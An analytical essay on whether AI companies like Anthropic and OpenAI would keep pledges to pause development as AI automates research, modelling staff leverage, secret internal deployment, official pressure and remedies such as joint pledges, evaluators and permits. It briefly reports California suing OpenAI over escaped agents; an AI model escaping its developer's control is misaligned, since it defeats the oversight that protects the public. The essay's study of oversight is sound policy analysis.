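The leading companies are somewhat larger than the invented firm. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5tn and, with private placements, raised more than $107bn, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On 1 December, OpenAI was still seeking up to $20bn at a $1.25tn valuation and had moved its own listing to the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5bn in its latest quarter. A company losing money this fast needs investors to believe in its next model, so a pause during fundraising could do more harm than the lost sales alone.

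Investors' valuations of these companies can shift by much more than $200bn. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2tn in early October, then cut their estimate to $1.4–1.5tn after the company briefed them on its finances later that month, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its quarterly sales growth had slowed from 145% to 45%. Doubts about the whole AI industry were also growing, so the briefing may not explain the entire drop. Still, if slower growth can cut a company's valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars, six months without a new model plausibly could too.

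Sales lost during the pause itself would account for only a small part of that. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* puts its annualised revenue at about $81bn at the end of October. If a six-month pause eliminated all revenue that depends on having a model that new, Anthropic would lose about $32bn. The loss would probably be smaller, because many customers would keep paying for the older models. Pausing would not save Anthropic much, though, because since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417bn for chips and servers regardless of demand.

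Most of the $200bn therefore has to come from a lasting loss of position, which depends on the claim that a research lead compounds. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of company researchers, policy experts and forecasters, sets out this claim. AI systems speed up AI research, the research produces better systems, and those systems speed up research further. If nothing else holds the process back, capabilities could grow extremely fast.

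If two companies are six months apart and each doubles its pace of research when it reaches the threshold, the first makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace before the second arrives. The gap between their models has then doubled, but the second company now works at double speed too and needs only six months to cover it. If the pace keeps rising, the leader's models pull further ahead, while the follower stays six months behind. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to use its better models to gain something the follower cannot copy, such as control of scarce chips.

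So far, leads in AI have not lasted. Yeni Safak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long, and the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. But this evidence comes from released models, which competitors can study and imitate much more easily than a system used only inside the company that built it.

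Experts also disagree about whether progress will accelerate. The workshop participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve this, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, but only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to an interview.

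A company's decision to keep or break a pledge, though, depends on the gain its leaders expect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the company's prospectus that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are imperfect evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, but leaders who did believe them would value six months very highly.

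Anthropic's founders are unusually free to accept a fall in the company's value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects the majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote to make the company race. The founders also together own about 10% of the company, so a $200bn fall in its value would cost them roughly $20bn.

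### Can staff still threaten to stop work?

OpenAI's employees got their way in November 2023 because the company could not have replaced nearly all of them at once. A threat to leave loses its force when the employer has another way to get the work done. A laboratory that can run thousands of AI systems as capable researchers might respond to a resignation by buying more computing time. One person Field and colleagues interviewed suggested that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1m in researchers' salaries. Brookings attributes pay packages of $5m or more to the scarcity of people who can do the work, and that scarcity would disappear if AI could do it too.

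Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have reached this point. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still decide what to research, and a company that loses those people can't replace them with more of these systems.

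Anthropic told investors in an updated filing that it might soon cross its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It had not classified any current model as past that threshold. It also did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

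Both companies assess their own progress. OpenAI can impress investors by announcing a milestone, while Anthropic takes on extra safety duties if it declares it has crossed its threshold. Neither measure shows how much of a strike's damage AI could now prevent, so halving *S* in the example remains an assumption.

Automation could also strengthen staff's position rather than weaken it. Toner and colleagues distinguish the engineering side of AI research, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from the scientific side, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas deserve computing power. AI has so far helped mostly with engineering. If AI systems do nearly all the engineering, the people who choose the experiments will direct far more work than before, and much more of it will halt if they stop working. One company employee at the workshop was using AI to generate around a thousand environments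 for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. His employer would lose more if he left now than if he had left before he had these tools.

On this view, *S* stays at $400bn and the firm keeps its pledge even when AI does half of the work, as long as a stoppage by the remaining people would still halt the research. This reply seems more convincing than the original argument while some essential step still needs a person. But relying on people for that step also gives companies a strong reason to automate it. One professor told Field and colleagues that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do everything they could to remove it. Staff leverage might therefore hold steady or even grow for a while, then collapse.

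A smaller group could also agree on a stoppage more easily, but the firm could then pay its members to keep working. If 200 people were essential, offering each of them $100m would cost the invented firm $20bn, a tenth of what it gains by breaking the pledge. The essential people may also not be the ones who most want a pause, since training runs could continue even if every safety researcher walked out.

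Anthropic's listing has made it harder to predict whether its staff would resign or strike. The Paypers expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. Employees who have sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign over a principle, but those who still hold most of their shares would lose a lot of money if a strike brought the share price down.

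### Research behind closed doors

Outsiders notice when a company launches a product, but they can't see it use a new model for its own research. A company could break a pause pledge without its customers noticing if it kept training and using models internally while selling them the old ones. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in their research before releasing them. They describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world. They add that the first transparency laws for advanced AI do not focus on signs of automated research.

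Seventeen of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' study expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. The most common reason was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Many also pointed out that computing power is scarce, and a company may earn more by using it for research than by serving customers. But in ten of the interviews, the need to bring in revenue and satisfy investors came up as a reason companies might release such models. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the largest fundraising rounds, which may have strengthened both pressures.

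Automation also removes witnesses. Suppose 100 people know that the invented firm has broken its pledge, and each independently has a 0.7% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about one half. If AI systems replace 80 of these people, the chance drops to 1 − 0.993²⁰, or about 13%. Even if the remaining staff could impose the full $400bn, the firm's expected loss would be only about $62bn.

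Outsiders may still learn what a company is doing. Field and colleagues' participants mentioned leaks and the industry's habit of boasting about its achievements. A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about important risks, which is how investors learned that Anthropic might soon reach its threshold. But these disclosures can protect the company, because people who buy shares after reading them will find it hard to claim they weren't warned. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, including the possibility that new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

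A company might also pass a threshold without knowing it. According to UA.News, Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had not always immediately recognised a significant acceleration and might fail to do so in future. An outsider would struggle to prove that the company had knowingly broken a pledge tied to that threshold.

### Officials who oppose a pause

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the Trump administration's view in September 2026. "We can't pause," he said, according to Axios, "because the Chinese won't pause." He thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Officials who believe this have no reason to punish a company for breaking a pause pledge. They may even punish it for keeping one, much as the Pentagon punished Anthropic over its limits on military use.

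If *R* falls to zero, even a firm whose staff can stop all work has an expected loss of only $210bn from breaking its pledge, while pausing costs it $200bn. An official penalty for pausing, *K*, of just over $10bn would be enough to make it carry on. According to Goel, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its positions on safety could expose it to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", so its leaders have evidently considered such a penalty.

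Other officials want companies to slow down or accept closer supervision. California has sued OpenAI over its escaped agents. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and influential critic of the industry, has attacked OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. The Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections also made investors expect more scrutiny, particularly of data centre construction, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Opposing a new data centre is very different from demanding that a company stop its research.

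If officials on the two sides were equally powerful, those who punish pausing would have more influence than those who punish breaking a pledge. Everyone can see that a company has paused, so it pays *K* for certain, but it pays *R* only if someone discovers that it broke its pledge. Suppose Washington threatened to cost the invented firm $50bn for pausing, and California threatened to cost it $50bn for secretly carrying on. With a 50% chance of exposure, the firm would expect to lose $50bn by pausing and $25bn by carrying on.

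A disaster could quickly change what officials want, but a pause pledge is supposed to work before one happens. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies that fear such responses already have some reason to be careful, though regulation prompted by one company's recklessness would affect them all.

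### The less careful rival

A company may also have a sincere reason, unrelated to profit, to break its pledge. If it pauses alone, a less careful competitor may take the lead and leave the world in more danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME this reason for removing the company's pause pledge, according to the newsletter Memorandum. The newsletter calls his logic coherent but adds that participants in every arms race have used it to explain why they could not stop.

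That reply shows that a careless company can use the argument as easily as a careful one. It does not refute the argument, because each side in a race may be right that stopping alone would achieve nothing. A leader who sincerely accepts the argument is hard to deter with penalties, because she would break the pledge even if doing so made the company no money.

There is good evidence for the argument's assumption that a rival is close enough to take the lead. If free models are only four months behind, a company that stopped for six months could fall behind systems that anyone can download and run without the developer's safety filters. The same evidence weakens the claim that a lead is worth $200bn, so a company would struggle to make the strongest version of both claims.

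It is much harder to show that the company is safer than its rival and that its extra care would change the outcome. Jacob Coxon, who knew both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead who shared Coxon's concern, thought his employer was trying its best, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

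If nobody knows how to control such a system, the world gains less from having the more careful company build it. The main advantage of a careful leader might be its willingness to stop later, when the danger is greater and it has more time to spare. But it is harder to believe a company would stop later if it has just broken a promise to stop.

The argument also reduces the blame a pledge-breaker faces. Employees who accept it may think resigning would make matters worse by helping the rival. Customers and voters are likely to judge a company less harshly if it claims to be protecting them from a reckless rival than if it admits to wanting the revenue. Officials such as Bessent already make the same case with China as the rival. Outsiders usually cannot check the argument, because they would have to compare two companies' private safeguards. If half of the employees who would otherwise have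 stopped work accepted the argument and stayed, *S* would fall from $400bn to $200bn and the invented firm would break its pledge, even though AI had replaced no one.

One way to judge a company's sincerity is to see whether it supports restrictions that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions", according to Fortune (2026). This fits the argument, but Anthropic risks little by saying it if such an agreement is unlikely. Support for a law that binds every company would be better evidence. OpenAI's record on such laws is mixed. It called for a stronger version of California's safety law in August but, according to Bores, worked against compulsory audits elsewhere.

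### Remedies and the terms they change

The table applies five remedies, one at a time, to a hypothetical firm facing a pause that would cost $200bn. Staff cannot yet stop work together, so the firm's expected loss starts at $60bn.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it would take to save the pledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint or conditional pledge | Lowers *G* | A pause that costs less than $60bn | A company that cheats in secret gains more |
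| Embedded evaluators | Raise *p* | Not enough alone, since certain exposure costs only $120bn | The company controls their access |
| Protected reporting | Raises *p* | Not enough alone, for the same reason | Fewer people left to report |
| Permits | Raise *R*, and lower *G* if rivals need them too | Official penalties above $330bn | Officials may not want a pause |
| Staff agreements made in advance | Raise *S* | A stoppage that would cost more than $330bn | AI may replace the people who signed |

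A joint pledge addresses the largest cost of a pause, because if all the leading companies stop together, customers have no better model to switch to and no company falls behind the others. The remaining costs, mostly delayed growth and rent on idle chips, could well come to less than $60bn. In a joint pause, companies also could not use the excuse that a less careful rival will take the lead.

A company gains most from breaking a joint pledge while its rivals keep to it. Suppose the invented firm's $200bn gain builds up evenly over the six months, and its rivals will restart their research as soon as they catch it. If they catch it after one month, it has gained about $33bn and suffers the full $120bn penalty. If nobody catches it, it keeps at least $200bn. A joint pledge therefore needs inspectors who can detect secret research within weeks. A conditional pledge, in which a company promises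 to pause only if named rivals do, would be easier to start because no company has to go first. But it needs the same inspectors, and each company could wait indefinitely for the others.

Embedded evaluators could do the inspecting. At these stakes they cannot make a firm keep a unilateral pledge by themselves, but they could make the difference if staff still had some leverage. When AI does half of the essential employees' work, exposure costs the invented firm $270bn, and the firm keeps its pledge if the chance of exposure is above 74%. The staff and evaluator in the earlier example together have a 70% chance of revealing a breach, so the expected loss is $189bn, slightly too little to deter the firm. Slightly better access for the evaluator would be enough, and METR's terms at Anthropic could plausibly provide it. Assessors who have to leave after a few weeks would miss most of a six-month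 pause.

Legally protecting people who report a breach would also raise *p*, and could be cheaper. California's law mainly protects staff who deal with critical safety risks. Near the threshold, the best witnesses might be the engineers who allocate chips to automated research, so a law written for that situation should cover both them and contractors. A company could also have AI systems search its records for breaches and alert an outside body, but this would help only if people had good reason to trust those systems.

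A permit system would require a company to get official approval before it trained or used a model above a certain level of danger. Officials could then threaten to keep a model off the market, which would be a far larger loss than any fine in California's current law. Permits would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, or they would give companies another reason not to release their best models. Participants in Field and colleagues' study were split on whether regulators should set red lines for automated research, though almost all favoured transparency. The biggest obstacle is political, because a government that shares Bessent's view would probably grant every permit, and no American permit could bind a laboratory in China.

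Employees could act without waiting for officials. While their company still needs them, they could sign an agreement to stop work if it trains a model past its threshold without the safeguards it promised. The agreement might take effect only once two thirds of the key researchers had signed, so that nobody took the risk alone. It would need a trigger that signatories could not dispute, such as a published finding by an embedded evaluator. Some would still back out, especially if the company offered them money. Brookings suggests more formal arrangements, including works councils that advise executives and a board member elected by staff. These could alert employees to a planned breach earlier, but the other directors could easily outvote the staff's member.

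Of the five, a joint pledge with strong inspection looks the most promising, because it makes keeping the promise cheaper and removes the best excuse for breaking it. It could also work alongside a partial staff agreement. If a joint pledge only halved the cost of the invented firm's pause, to $100bn, the firm would keep its promise even after AI had taken over half of its essential employees' work, because breaking it would still cost an expected $135bn.

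Staff agreements are the most urgent remedy, because employees may lose the power to make them. Anthropic was considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News. The company could make such a promise easy to check by naming the people who must approve each major training run. Some employees could then still refuse approval and report what they saw. The approvals would also slow the company down, giving its leaders a reason to revise the promise once automated research became fast enough.
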